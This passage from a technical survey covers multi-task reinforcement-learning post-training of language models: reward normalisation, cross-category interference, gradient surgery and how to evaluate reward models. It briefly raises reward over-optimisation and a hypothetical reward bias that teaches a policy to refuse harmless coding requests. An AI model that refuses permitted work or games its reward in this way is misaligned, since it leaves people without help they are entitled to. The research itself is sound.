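The method comes from game-playing agents. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) trained a single agent on 57 Atari games whose scores run on very different scales. The size of an update grows in proportion to the scale of the rewards, so high-scoring games dominated the training. PopArt normalises each game's updates using a running mean and standard deviation for that game. On a scale where a random player gets 0% and a human 100%, PopArt raised the agent's median score from 0.3% to 107% when it trained on the original game scores. Clipping all rewards to a narrow range, the usual remedy at the time, gave a median of 59.7% alone and 110.7% when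 combined with PopArt.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *AgentRL* (2025) normalises advantages within each task to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained on nine types of task with different reward functions and measured how much the average size of the advantages varied across task types. The standard deviation was 54% of the mean with no divisor, 34% with GRPO's per-prompt divisor and 18% with one divisor per task.

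They compute that divisor by measuring the variance of the rewards within each prompt, averaging it over all prompts in a task, and taking the square root. This suits reward models well because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, which doesn't affect the variance within a prompt but would inflate a standard deviation taken over a whole category.

The benefits are much smaller for language models than on Atari. Lv and colleagues raised the average over six benchmarks from 62.2 with GRPO to 63.0, using a method that also reweighted prompts by difficulty. One benchmark improved by 4.5 points while another lost 2.0. Cai and colleagues applied per-task normalisation to a Qwen model trained on a mixture of math and chat, and the chat average rose from 38.0 to 42.5 while math stayed level (58.9 and 58.8). Both comparisons started from GRPO, which had already removed most of the difference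 in scale, and neither used PPO with a value network.

Equal reward scales don't guarantee that categories influence training equally. *PAC* (2026) splits the size of a task's update into two factors, the size of the advantages and the size of the gradient of the responses' log-probabilities. Normalising rewards affects only the advantages. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that larger gradients went with larger learning gains within a task but not across tasks, so a category can dominate training without having more to gain from it. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that tasks also learn at different speeds, which normalisation doesn't correct. Normalisation also doesn't change the direction of a gradient. After it has turned proxy B into proxy A, chat training still lowers the math reward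 by 0.25.

### The value network

PPO usually estimates the expected score of a response with a second network, the value network, and subtracts this estimate from the actual score to get the advantage. One value network normally serves all categories. It is trained to reduce squared error, so if the chat scores double, the same relative error on chat adds four times as much to the loss. The network then fits chat more closely and math less closely, which makes the math advantages less precise.

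In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, errors in the value network's predictions add noise but don't bias the update, because any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels out on average. Many versions of PPO also use these predictions to estimate the reward still to come, so the errors can bias the update too. Hessel and colleagues gave their value network a separate output for each game, and training on a game updated only that game's output. The policy didn't receive a label for the game, so a similar design for language models would need category labels during training but not afterwards.

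The value network can also make training runs differ. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the established practice is to initialize it from the reward model, so a gold run and a proxy run begin with different value networks even when all their settings are the same.

### The KL penalty and the choice of checkpoint

The KL penalty has no effect on the first step, since its gradient is zero at the starting policy. As the policy moves, the penalty pulls its math responses back towards the original ones, whether math training or chat training moved them. It should limit the harm that one category does to another. The category test had no penalty, so nothing pulled the math responses back.

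Some implementations create a new link between categories by the way they combine the penalty and the normalisation. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source PPO code first divides all rewards by a single standard deviation, taken from a calibration dataset, and then subtracts the KL penalty. If doubling the chat scores makes that standard deviation 1.58 times as large, the math rewards shrink by the same factor while the penalty stays the same. This has the same effect on math as raising β by 58%, so even the ideal policy for a math prompt depends on the chat scores. REINFORCE++ avoids this problem by subtracting the penalty before normalising, which shrinks the reward and the penalty equally.

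Developers also usually save several versions of a policy during training and release one of them. Suppose that after 100 steps the gold reward has risen by 0.2 on math and 0.5 on chat, and after 300 steps by 0.1 on math and 1.0 on chat. A developer who chooses by the average will release the later version and lose half of the gain on math. With a reward model that had the same math scores but poorer chat scores, the developer might have stopped at step 100. Choosing one version for all categories would link them in this way even if each category had its own parameters.

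### More than one step

The first-order formula is accurate only for a small step. Over several steps, training on chat changes the math gradient, and an update can undo an earlier one even if the two categories' gradients were unrelated at the start.

In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave Qwen3-4B one update on math prompts and then one on chat prompts, using different prompts each time. They measured how much the chat update damaged performance on other math prompts. The alignment of the two gradients, computed at the same model weights, had a correlation of only -0.19 with the damage. A measure of how far the second update reversed the first one's changes to token probabilities had a correlation of 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.69. The updates changed only the model's last layers and used GRPO's advantages instead of PPO with a value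 network. Even with these limitations, the results suggest that one measurement of the gradients won't reliably predict interference over a whole training run.

### Four explanations for the weak match under PPO

Interference could have weakened the match between category accuracy and category regret in the flipped-label experiment. So could run-to-run noise, small gains in some categories, or policy responses that drifted from those used to measure accuracy.

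One pattern in the category tables favours interference over noise. Between best-of-n and PPO, the average correlation with NDR across the five categories fell by 0.09 for Safety accuracy, 0.11 for Code, 0.15 for Chat, 0.16 for ChatHard and 0.28 for Math (calculated from the two tables). It is not obvious why noise would make Math accuracy a worse predictor while leaving Safety accuracy almost as good as before. If categories influence one another, Safety and Code accuracy should lose the least predictive power, because those categories have the most prompts and so contribute most to a shared update. But the two largest of five categories would have the two smallest drops by chance one time in ten.

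Small gains plausibly explain the particularly weak results on math. This explanation is compatible with interference, since a negative cross term can make the gold run's gain on a category small.

There is direct evidence that PPO and best-of-n depend on different parts of the reward model's ranking. Wen and colleagues sorted sampled responses by gold reward and measured the reward model's accuracy on pairs from different parts of the list. Accuracy best predicted regret for best-of-n when the pairs compared middling responses with poor ones, and for PPO when they compared very good responses with middling ones. They think this is because PPO moves the policy further towards responses with high gold reward. This shift could also explain why matched correlations fell more than unmatched ones. A reward model's general quality may carry over to new kinds of responses better than its specific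 skill at judging the original policy's math solutions.

Another of their results fits poorly with the idea that PPO blends all prompts together. As they paraphrased more of the test prompts, the correlation between accuracy and regret kept falling under PPO but was less affected under best-of-n. If PPO made individual prompts matter less, paraphrasing should have weakened the correlation less under PPO than under best-of-n.

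The improvement in the overall correlation with a moderate KL penalty doesn't help to decide, because a penalty reduces interference and drift and may also make training more stable. Three other experiments would separate the explanations better:

| Explanation | PPO on one category at a time | Averaging repeated runs | Doubling the scores of one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Match returns | Match stays weak | Results on other categories change |
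| Run-to-run noise | Match stays weak | Match returns | Other categories change only at random |
| Small gains | Match returns if the gains grow | Match improves a little | Other categories change only at random |
| Drifting responses | Match stays weak | Match stays weak | Other categories change only at random |

Training on one category at a time would take 50 PPO runs for ten reward models and five categories, though each run could be short. Doubling one category's scores would take less compute. It requires no new reward models, and the accuracies don't need to be measured again because doubling doesn't change them. It would need a few repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance, and it wouldn't work with per-prompt normalisation, which cancels the doubling before it reaches the policy.

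## How large are cross-category effects in training runs?

In experiments from 2026, training a language model on one category changed its results on another by between a fraction of a point and almost 30 points. Training on code can improve math, but training on math can undo earlier gains on chat. These experiments measure interference between categories, not regret. None directly tests whether a reward model's errors on one category raise regret on another, though two come close.

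Cai and colleagues trained policies on math, general chat and instruction following. Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) used the same three categories in *CARE-RL*. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) used math, code, question answering (QA) and creative writing in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) covers math, code, science, instruction following and agent tasks, in which the model calls tools over several turns.

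| Study | Starting models | Categories scored by a checker | Categories scored by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Math, instruction following | Chat (a public Skywork reward model) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | Math, instruction following | Chat (a judge built on Qwen3-8B) |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Math, code, QA | Creative writing (a judge with 235 billion parameters) |
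| *To Mix or To Merge* | Qwen3-4B-Base, after supervised training on 14 million examples | All five | None |

All four used GRPO or a close variant. A checker is a program that compares the final answer with a known one, runs code against tests, or verifies that a response obeys rules such as a word limit. Only chat and creative writing therefore got their scores from the kind of model whose accuracy a reward-model benchmark measures.

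### Related and distant categories

The simplest experiment is to train on one category and test on the others. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B:

| Trained on | Math | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| Math | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Instruction following | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |

Each run improved the category it trained on by 7 to 10 points and changed the others by 2 points or less. Math training lowered the other two categories by 1.0 on average, which could be noise, because the chat averages alone have a standard deviation of about 1.2 from sampling the test answers and the researchers trained with a single random seed. Chat training had larger effects, lowering math by 1.9 and raising instruction following by 2.0.

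The results in *To Mix or To Merge* are much more positive. Across its five single-category runs, scores on benchmarks outside the training category rose in 33 of 36 comparisons, and the three declines were at most 0.74 points. Math training raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, from 42.7 to 58.5, above the 53.8 from science training. Instruction-following training raised the score on AIME'24, a math competition, from 56.0 to 67.8. Tool use was the exception, as training on other categories changed tool-use scores by at most 0.6 points.

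Ding and colleagues found that training on one category can raise or lower scores in another. Training on code raised the math score from 43.2 to 59.6, about 70% of the gain from training on math itself. Training on math improved code by only 22% as much as training on code did. Training on creative writing lowered math from 43.2 to 39.8 and code from 29.6 to 28.2.

These results fit the idea that related categories help one another and distant ones compete. Math, code and science problems all require long chains of reasoning that end in a checkable answer, whereas writing a good story doesn't. Some of the gains may also come from habits that help with any checked task, such as working longer or giving the answer in the required form. A policy has to learn these habits only once, so the same training might help much less after that.

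### Training in sequence

Ding and colleagues found that QA training can raise or lower math scores, depending on the model it starts from. It raised them from 43.2 to 55.3 when it started from the original model, but lowered them from 66.5 to 59.9 when it started from a policy already trained on code and math. An experiment that measures transfer only from the original model would miss the drop.

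The table shows how results on one category changed when training moved on to other categories. For Cai and colleagues' policies, the "before" score comes from training on the first category alone.

| Study and model | Earlier training | Later training | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | Math | Chat | 29.2 | -0.1 |
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Chat | Math | Chat | 47.9 | 41.0 |
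| Cai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Math | Chat | Math | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Instruction following | Chat, then math | Instruction following | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Code, then math | QA, then creative writing | Math | 66.5 | 57.7 |
| Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Code | Math, QA, then creative writing | Code | 52.7 | 50.5 |

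WildBench's wider scale inflates Llama's 29.3-point drop in the chat average. WildBench runs from -100 to 100, while the other two benchmarks in the average run from 0 to 100. Its score fell from 35.6 to -35.0, which accounts for 80% of the drop. Scores fell on all three benchmarks, and with all three on a scale from 0 to 100, the average would still fall by a large amount, from 39.9 to 22.4.

The other studies are easier to compare by the share of an earlier gain that later training removed. Qwen3-4B lost 1.9 of the 9.9 points it had gained on instruction following, or 19%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost 8.8 of the 23.3 points it had gained on math, or 38%.

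Longer training on the second category lowered scores on the first category more. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chat for four epochs, which brought its chat average to 50.7. Two epochs of math then reduced that average to 47.2, and four reduced it to 40.3. Zhang and colleagues found smaller effects, possibly because they trained for only one epoch per category and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

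Training on one category first can also limit what the policy learns from the second. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.9 on chat when trained on chat alone, but only 38.3 when trained on math first. The researchers attribute this to entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. Math training usually lowers entropy, which leaves fewer kinds of chat response to reinforce, while chat training usually raises it. They recommend training on chat first, but their Llama results favour the opposite order. Training on math first gave 32.1 on math and 31.0 on chat, compared with 36.0 and -0.1 for chat first.

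With a third stage added, results can depend heavily on the order of training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.9 on math when trained on chat, then math, then instruction following, but 0.9 when the first two stages were swapped. After the swap, it still averaged 35.3 on tests of general knowledge and logic, so it hadn't stopped working altogether. Perhaps it no longer gave its math answers in a form that the grader could read, but the paper doesn't explain the score.

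Eleven of the 16 benchmark scores that *CARE-RL* reports for two sequentially trained Qwen2.5-7B policies match scores in Cai and colleagues' paper to the decimal, some under a different benchmark's name. *CARE-RL* doesn't explain the matches. The Qwen3-4B results above aren't part of this overlap, because Cai and colleagues didn't test that model, but those results still need independent confirmation.

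### Training on a mixture

When categories are trained in sequence, no later training repairs the damage that the last one does. In a mixture, every category keeps contributing updates, so one would expect less damage. Ding and colleagues found this for math, which scored 64.8 after joint training, compared with 57.7 at the end of the sequence and 66.8 after training on math alone. Code scored slightly lower in the mixture (48.6) than at the end of the sequence (50.5).

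*To Mix or To Merge* found that a policy trained on a mixture of categories beat the specialist trained on the relevant category on six of nine benchmarks. The mixed policy gained 3.5 points on AIME'24 and 1.6 on tool use but lost about 2 on each of two coding tests. Its training run was longer, at 1,000 steps compared with 400 for each specialist. But only a quarter of its prompts were math, so it saw fewer math prompts than the math specialist and still did better on math.

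The paper also compares the two policies on each of the 30 problems of AIME'25, with 64 attempts per problem. According to its text, mixed training helped on 16 problems, hurt on 11 and made no difference on three, but its table shows 12 gains, nine losses and nine ties. Four problems improved by 21 to 50 percentage points, and without them the mixed policy would have done worse overall. The average increase of 3.0 points, from 70.4 to 73.4, is therefore compatible with substantial interference on individual problems.

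Benchmark scores may also miss some damage. *To Mix or To Merge* tested whether each policy could judge if its own reasoning supported a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 83.3% accuracy across four test sets. The five specialists scored between 77.0% and 91.1%, but the mixed policy scored only 58.1%, even though it was better at solving the problems. The policies judged different responses, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

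Two other studies found that training on a mixture of categories worked less well than training on each one separately. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on math, chat, instruction following and code, both together and separately. The mixed policy did clearly worse than the separate ones in math, chat and instruction following, and less so in code. Cai and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.0 on chat after training on equal amounts of math and chat, and 47.9 after training on chat alone. Even with 90% math prompts, the mixed policy did worse on math than a policy trained only on math.

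However, nearly all of that shortfall on chat comes from one benchmark. The mixed policy scored 26.2 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.2 for the chat specialist. On WildBench, which also tests open-ended requests, it scored 47.1, slightly above the specialist's 44.7. When the researchers added instruction following to the mixture, the chat average rose to 49.3, above the specialist's score. Either instruction following removed the conflict between math and chat, or results vary so much between runs that the size of the conflict can't be estimated reliably from a single mixed run.

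A more direct way to test for a conflict is to remove it. Cai and colleagues did this with *gradient surgery*, an older method for training on several tasks. When the gradients of two categories, g₁ and g₂, have a negative inner product, the method changes the first to

```
g₁  -  [ (g₁ · g₂) / (g₂ · g₂) ] · g₂
```

and changes the second in the same way. In the two-parameter example of the previous section, the math gradient is (1, 0) and the chat gradient (-0.5, 2). Surgery turns the chat gradient into (0, 2), which no longer lowers the math reward.

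The researchers applied surgery separately to each module of the network, such as one layer's attention block. With the mixture of math and chat, surgery raised Qwen2.5-7B's chat average from 38.0 to 50.6 and its math average from 58.9 to 60.0, which supports the idea that conflicting gradients caused the shortfall. With three categories, though, it lowered both averages slightly, from 49.3 to 48.2 on chat and from 59.3 to 58.8 on math. For Llama-3.1-8B, surgery raised the chat average by 9.4 and 7.6 points in the two mixtures, while the math average changed by less than a point in one and rose by exactly one point in the other.

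Lin and colleagues compared gradient surgery with a method that gives one category more weight in each update and discourages that update from reversing reductions in token probabilities from recent updates. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, the method's average was 5.7% higher than gradient surgery's.

### Where the conflict sits

Ding and colleagues found almost no conflict between the math and QA gradients when they compared them over the whole network. The cosine between the two, which is their inner product after scaling both to length 1, stayed near zero throughout joint training. Yet QA training lowered the math-trained policy's score by 6.6 points. The gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and agreed in others, so neither pattern showed up in the average over the network.

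For each category, they then identified the 10% of neurons in each layer that training had changed most. For every pair of categories, the two sets shared fewer than 19% of their combined neurons. They call this a weak overlap, but two random sets of this size would share only about 5%. *To Mix or To Merge* measured changed weights instead of neurons and found an overlap of 45 to 48%, compared with 18% for random sets. The two studies describe their results differently, but both found more overlap than chance would produce.

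The overlap is greater among the neurons that are most active when the model answers. By the same measure, math and QA share 51.5% of them, while creative writing shares only 26 to 30% with each of the other categories. QA training can therefore affect math through neurons that math training hardly changed. Among neurons that both categories changed a lot, the changes from code and math training mostly point in the same direction, while those from math and QA training conflict in layers 3 to 6 but agree in layers 14 to 21.

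To test whether these places matter, Ding and colleagues undid part of what QA training had changed, without further training. They chose neurons that were active in both categories and that QA training had changed a lot, in a direction opposed to math training. Undoing the changes to these neurons, with a budget of 1.3%, recovered 20% of the lost math accuracy, while undoing changes to randomly chosen neurons made math slightly worse. A version that included attention units, with a budget of 9.8%, recovered 57% and lowered QA by only 0.13 points.

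A second-order formula helps to explain how training can do damage when the gradients hardly conflict. If later training moves the parameters by δ, the loss on math (which is lower for a better policy) changes by

```
change in math loss  =  g · δ  +  ½ · δᵀ H δ
```

where g is the gradient of the math loss before the move and H describes how that gradient changes along the way. Early in training, g is large, so a move that happens to point downhill improves math. After math training has converged, g is close to zero and the second term matters more. It is positive in directions where the math loss curves upwards. This fits the finding that QA training helps math at first and harms it later.

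The curvature measurements only partly support this. In the math-trained policy, curvature was 4.5 to 7.4 times as high along the changes that the researchers later undid as along random ones. But it became negative later in the QA stage, where the simple picture of moving uphill from a minimum no longer holds. Briefly retraining on math after the whole sequence raised the math score from 57.7 to 66.0, close to its earlier peak, and lowered the creative writing score by about half a point, so the later stages hadn't erased what the policy had learned about math. All these figures come from single training runs, though the researchers saw the same pattern, with a smaller loss, in a Phi model.

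### Do reward errors spread?

Interference changes the ranking of reward models by math results only if the amount it lowers math performance depends on which reward model scored the other categories. Most of the comparisons above use one source of reward per category, so they can't show whether it does.

The nearest test comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following, then chat, then math, and compared two judges for the chat stage. The direct judge simply scored each response. The adaptive judge first decided for each prompt whether to judge the response as a whole or against a list of requirements. On three benchmarks, the direct judge was 58 to 65% accurate and the adaptive judge 82 to 85%. The researchers tried both judges with ordinary training and with a method that weakens updates that conflict with what the model learned in earlier stages.

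| Training method | Chat judge | Math | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Direct | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| Ordinary | Adaptive | 62.0 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| With protection of earlier stages | Direct | 63.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| With protection of earlier stages | Adaptive | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 |

Using the more accurate judge for chat rewards raised chat scores by 2.9 and 3.4 points. Math scores fell by 0.3 and 0.6 points, and instruction-following scores rose by the same amounts. These smaller changes could be noise. The results are mild evidence against reward errors in one category having large effects on others.

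However, the design could hide cross-category effects, because math came last and training against its own checker could repair any damage from the chat stage. Instruction following is more informative because nothing repaired it afterwards, but it never shared a batch with chat either. In a mixture, errors in the chat reward would compete with the math signal at every step. The paper also doesn't report how the two judges' errors differ. If both judges score long answers higher, for example, they could affect math in the same way despite their different accuracies.

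Cai and colleagues found some evidence that the way one category is scored can affect results on another. They trained on math and then on chat, varying the math reward but keeping the chat reward the same, and tested the final policies on chat. Adding a length penalty on math responses slightly lowered the chat scores, as did loosening the check on whether a math response had its reasoning and answer in the right format.

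Math results fell sharply during the chat stage in runs without a strict format rule, but kept rising in runs with one. This difference may not be due to the format rule alone, because the runs without it also included an entropy bonus. The researchers chose the length penalty and format checks deliberately, whereas a reward model's errors are usually unplanned and harder to describe.

A bias could spread in the same way. If a reward model overrates long chat answers, the policy may learn to write at length everywhere. If it overrates refusals, the policy may refuse harmless coding requests. None of the five studies tests either case, and none trains on safety prompts, although Safety accuracy was the best overall predictor in the PPO results of the direct test. All five also use GRPO or a variant of it, whose per-prompt normalisation would hide any effect of reward scale. A closer test would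 use PPO on a fixed mixture, keep the math checker unchanged, and replace only the chat reward model with versions with a known bias.

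## How should category accuracy be measured and used to choose a reward model?

Category accuracy is most useful for ruling out bad reward models. To choose among the rest, a developer should test how each one affects the policy, first with best-of-n sampling and then in short training runs. This order saves money because accuracy is the cheapest to measure and training is the most expensive. Even as a first filter, accuracy's usefulness depends on the quality of the test set.

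### Prompts and responses like the policy's own

Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the test prompts, either by rewording a prompt or by writing a new one in the same category. This weakened the link between accuracy and regret more under PPO than under best-of-n. So two sets of prompts with the same label, such as coding, may not be interchangeable. A developer should measure accuracy on prompts like those the policy will train on, and hold some of them back for this purpose.

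The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers told GPT-4o to turn safety-related prompts into safe ones, which can change the right response from a refusal to a helpful answer. But that change wouldn't explain why the effect was larger under PPO.

Rewording can also change which response a reward model scores higher. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that minor changes to the input greatly reduced the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to well below chance. A developer can check for this by scoring each test item in two or three wordings. Wu and colleagues also trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved the loss of accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard section.

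The quality of the test responses also matters. Pairs of middling and poor responses are the most useful for best-of-n, but a developer who plans to use PPO should include pairs of fairly good responses, such as a correct solution and one with a single late mistake.

It is less clear which model should write the test responses. Wen and colleagues compared four language models as the sole source of responses. The policy's starting model gave the highest correlation for PPO (0.648) but the lowest for best-of-n (0.644), and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between samples. A mixture of responses from the policy and several other models is a reasonable default.

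Using five responses per prompt instead of two gives ten comparisons instead of one. This raised the Spearman correlation with NDR only slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO, but the correlation also varied less than half as much with the choice of sampled responses. Expected calibration error, which measures whether the reward model is right as often as the gaps between its scores imply, was a very weak predictor, with correlations of 0.173 and 0.063.

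More responses per prompt aren't always worth the cost. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of responses, it was generally better to have more per prompt than to have more prompts. But when they simulated a fixed budget of noisy human comparisons, extra responses per prompt gave quickly diminishing benefits for best-of-n and no significant advantage for PPO. Extra responses make most sense in math and code, where a program can grade them at almost no cost.

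### Sampling error

A category score is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. If a reward model has accuracy p on m prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

```
1.96 · sqrt( p(1-p) / m )
```

The table applies this to five of the six domains in RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.), using accuracies typical of strong reward models. It leaves out Ties, which has its own scoring rule.

| Domain | Prompts | Example accuracy | Margin of error |
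|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 75% | ±3.9 points |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 40% | ±7.6 points |
| Math | 183 | 70% | ±6.6 points |
| Safety | 450 | 90% | ±2.8 points |
| Focus | 495 | 90% | ±2.6 points |

A math score of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy from 63.4% to 76.6%. Of the 21 top-ranked models that Malik and colleagues list, 15 have math scores in that range.

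Comparing two reward models on the same prompts is more precise than these margins suggest. Some prompts are easy for both models and some are hard for both, and these don't affect the difference between their scores. Only the prompts on which one model is right and the other wrong matter. Suppose reward model A alone is right on a prompts and reward model B alone on b prompts. The margin of error for the difference is then

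```
1.96 · sqrt( a + b - (a-b)²/m ) / m
```

For example, suppose A is right on 128 of the 183 math prompts and B on 119, a difference of 4.9 points. If A alone is right on 17 prompts and B alone on 8, the margin of error on that difference is 5.3 points. Testing the two models on separate sets of 183 prompts would give a margin of 9.6 points. The difference is smaller than either margin, so the models could be equally accurate. At the same rate of disagreement, reducing the paired margin to 2.5 points would take about 825 prompts.

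Five responses to a prompt give ten pairwise comparisons, which aren't independent because they share the prompt and reuse the same responses. Treating them as ten separate observations makes the margin of error look too small. The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts with replacement many times, recompute the score each time, and see how much it varies.

The top score in a long list of reward models also tends to overstate that model's true accuracy. If 20 reward models all had a true math accuracy of 70% and made independent mistakes, the best of them would score about 76% on 183 prompts by luck. In practice, models tend to make mistakes on the same prompts, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A developer should therefore keep several candidates and score them again on new prompts.

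### When style gives the answer away

A test set with enough prompts can still measure the wrong thing. In RewardBench's math pairs, people wrote the correct solutions, and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the incorrect ones. People often skip steps, and their solutions average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for the machine-written ones (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*). A reward model could therefore do well on these pairs just by preferring shorter solutions.

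The same group, Kim, Kang and colleagues, had earlier introduced a replacement called RewardMATH in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). It has 483 problems, each with one correct solution and nine incorrect ones. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions so that they look machine-written, like the incorrect ones. A reward model succeeds on a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others. *AceMath* (2024), a report on math language models, contrasts accuracies above 95% on RewardBench's math pairs with about 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH.

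Part of that gap comes from the format. A reward model with an independent 95% chance of winning each comparison would win all nine on only 63% of problems. The actual figure should be somewhat higher, because the nine comparisons share a correct solution and wins would tend to occur together. The format alone therefore can't explain a fall to 30%, so the new pairs must also be harder. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) picks one of the nine incorrect solutions at random, which removes the difference in format and brings the chance level back to 50%.

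RewardMATH also ranks reward models differently from RewardBench. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, which was among the best on RewardBench's math pairs, scored lower on RewardMATH than the reward model that had come last on RewardBench. Best-of-n sampling also over-optimised it quickly. Across the reward models tested, the results of optimised policies correlated strongly with RewardMATH scores but hardly at all with RewardBench's math scores.

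Kim and colleagues (2025) compared 16 test designs using 14 publicly available reward models. They measured each reward model's over-optimisation on math problems as the gap between its best-of-n results and the gold model's, divided by the gold model's gain. This resembles 1 - NDR averaged over many values of n. For six of the designs and two policies, the table shows r², the share of the variation in over-optimisation that each test score accounts for.

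| Correct response | Incorrect responses | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o response in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
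| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

RewardBench's design (top row) explains almost none of the variation. Rewriting the human solutions helps a little, but taking the incorrect solutions from a variety of models helps much more. Restyling a single incorrect response adds little because all three versions contain the same mistake.

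The best designs also predicted math results after PPO, with an r² above 0.83, or a correlation of about 0.91. In the PPO experiment of Wen and colleagues, the correlation between Math accuracy and Math NDR was only 0.145. A good test set may therefore predict math results under PPO, at least when the reward models vary widely and the experiment covers only math. The r² is probably somewhat too high, because Kim and colleagues compared many designs on the same 14 reward models. They also found that the designs most closely related to over-optimisation weren't the best predictors of PPO results, and they warn against treating over-optimisation as the goal.

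*RM-Bench* measures the influence of style directly. GPT-4o writes both responses in most pairs, and each response comes in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model scored a correct sentence 4.48, a version with the wrong physical concept 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake 4.66.

Comparing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons. The benchmark labels a comparison easy when the better response has the richer style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the worse response has the richer style.

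| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |

The Skywork model had the highest average of the models tested, but its hard accuracy was only 28.4% on math and 30.7% on code. When a wrong solution was longer or better formatted than the correct one, the model scored the wrong one higher about 70% of the time. SOLAR and RM-Mistral have similar averages, but SOLAR does better when the correct response is the plainer one, and RM-Mistral has the opposite bias. A policy trained with RM-Mistral could therefore raise its score by writing longer answers without making them more accurate. A developer should look at the easy and hard scores separately for each category.

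*RM-Bench* also compares category accuracy with PPO results, using four reward models trained on different preference data. Accuracy on math, code and safety had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the policies' results on the same categories, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, one for each reward model and category. The researchers used hard accuracy for math and safety but normal accuracy for code, explaining that code tends to have a consistent style. This choice may have raised the correlation. They don't report how well accuracy on one category predicted results on another, so we can't tell from the correlation whether matching the categories helped.

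Style bias in RewardBench's pairs doesn't explain Wen and colleagues' weak math result under PPO, because the category tables in their paper used newly sampled responses.

### Screening candidates before training

The search for a reward model should start with models that share the policy's base model and training prompts, because mismatched reward models did poorly under PPO in tests by Malik and colleagues.

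The developer should next measure accuracy in each category, with margins of error, on a test set built as described above. They should drop only the candidates that are clearly worse than the best one in a paired comparison. Of 20 candidates, perhaps eight will remain.

The developer should then sample responses from the policy itself, for example 16 responses to each of 200 prompts per category, and score them with every remaining reward model. Very low reward variance in a category suggests that training may be slow there, and very different variances across categories suggest that one category may dominate a mixed run. The developer can also use these samples to compute the harm-aware accuracy proposed by Shang and colleagues, which often predicts training results a little better than ordinary accuracy.

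Best-of-n is the first test of what a reward model's choices do to the results. An independent judge has to grade the responses that the reward model picks. A checker is best for math and code. For chat, people can do the grading, or a language model that didn't help to train or label data for any of the candidates. With a checker, the share of the available gain is easy to calculate:

```
share = (chosen - average) / (best available - average)
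```

Suppose 40% of the policy's responses to math prompts are correct, and 80% of prompts have at least one correct response among the 16. If the reward model picks a correct response for 60% of prompts, it achieves (60 - 40)/(80 - 40), or half the available gain. This fraction is the best-of-n NDR with the checker as the gold reward.

It is worth repeating the calculation for several values of n, because some reward models choose well among four responses but badly among 64. This doesn't require new samples. If the policy wrote N responses to a prompt, sort them from the lowest to the highest reward-model score and let g_i be the judge's mark for the i-th. The expected mark under best-of-n is

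```
sum over i from n to N of   g_i · C(i-1, n-1) / C(N, n)
```

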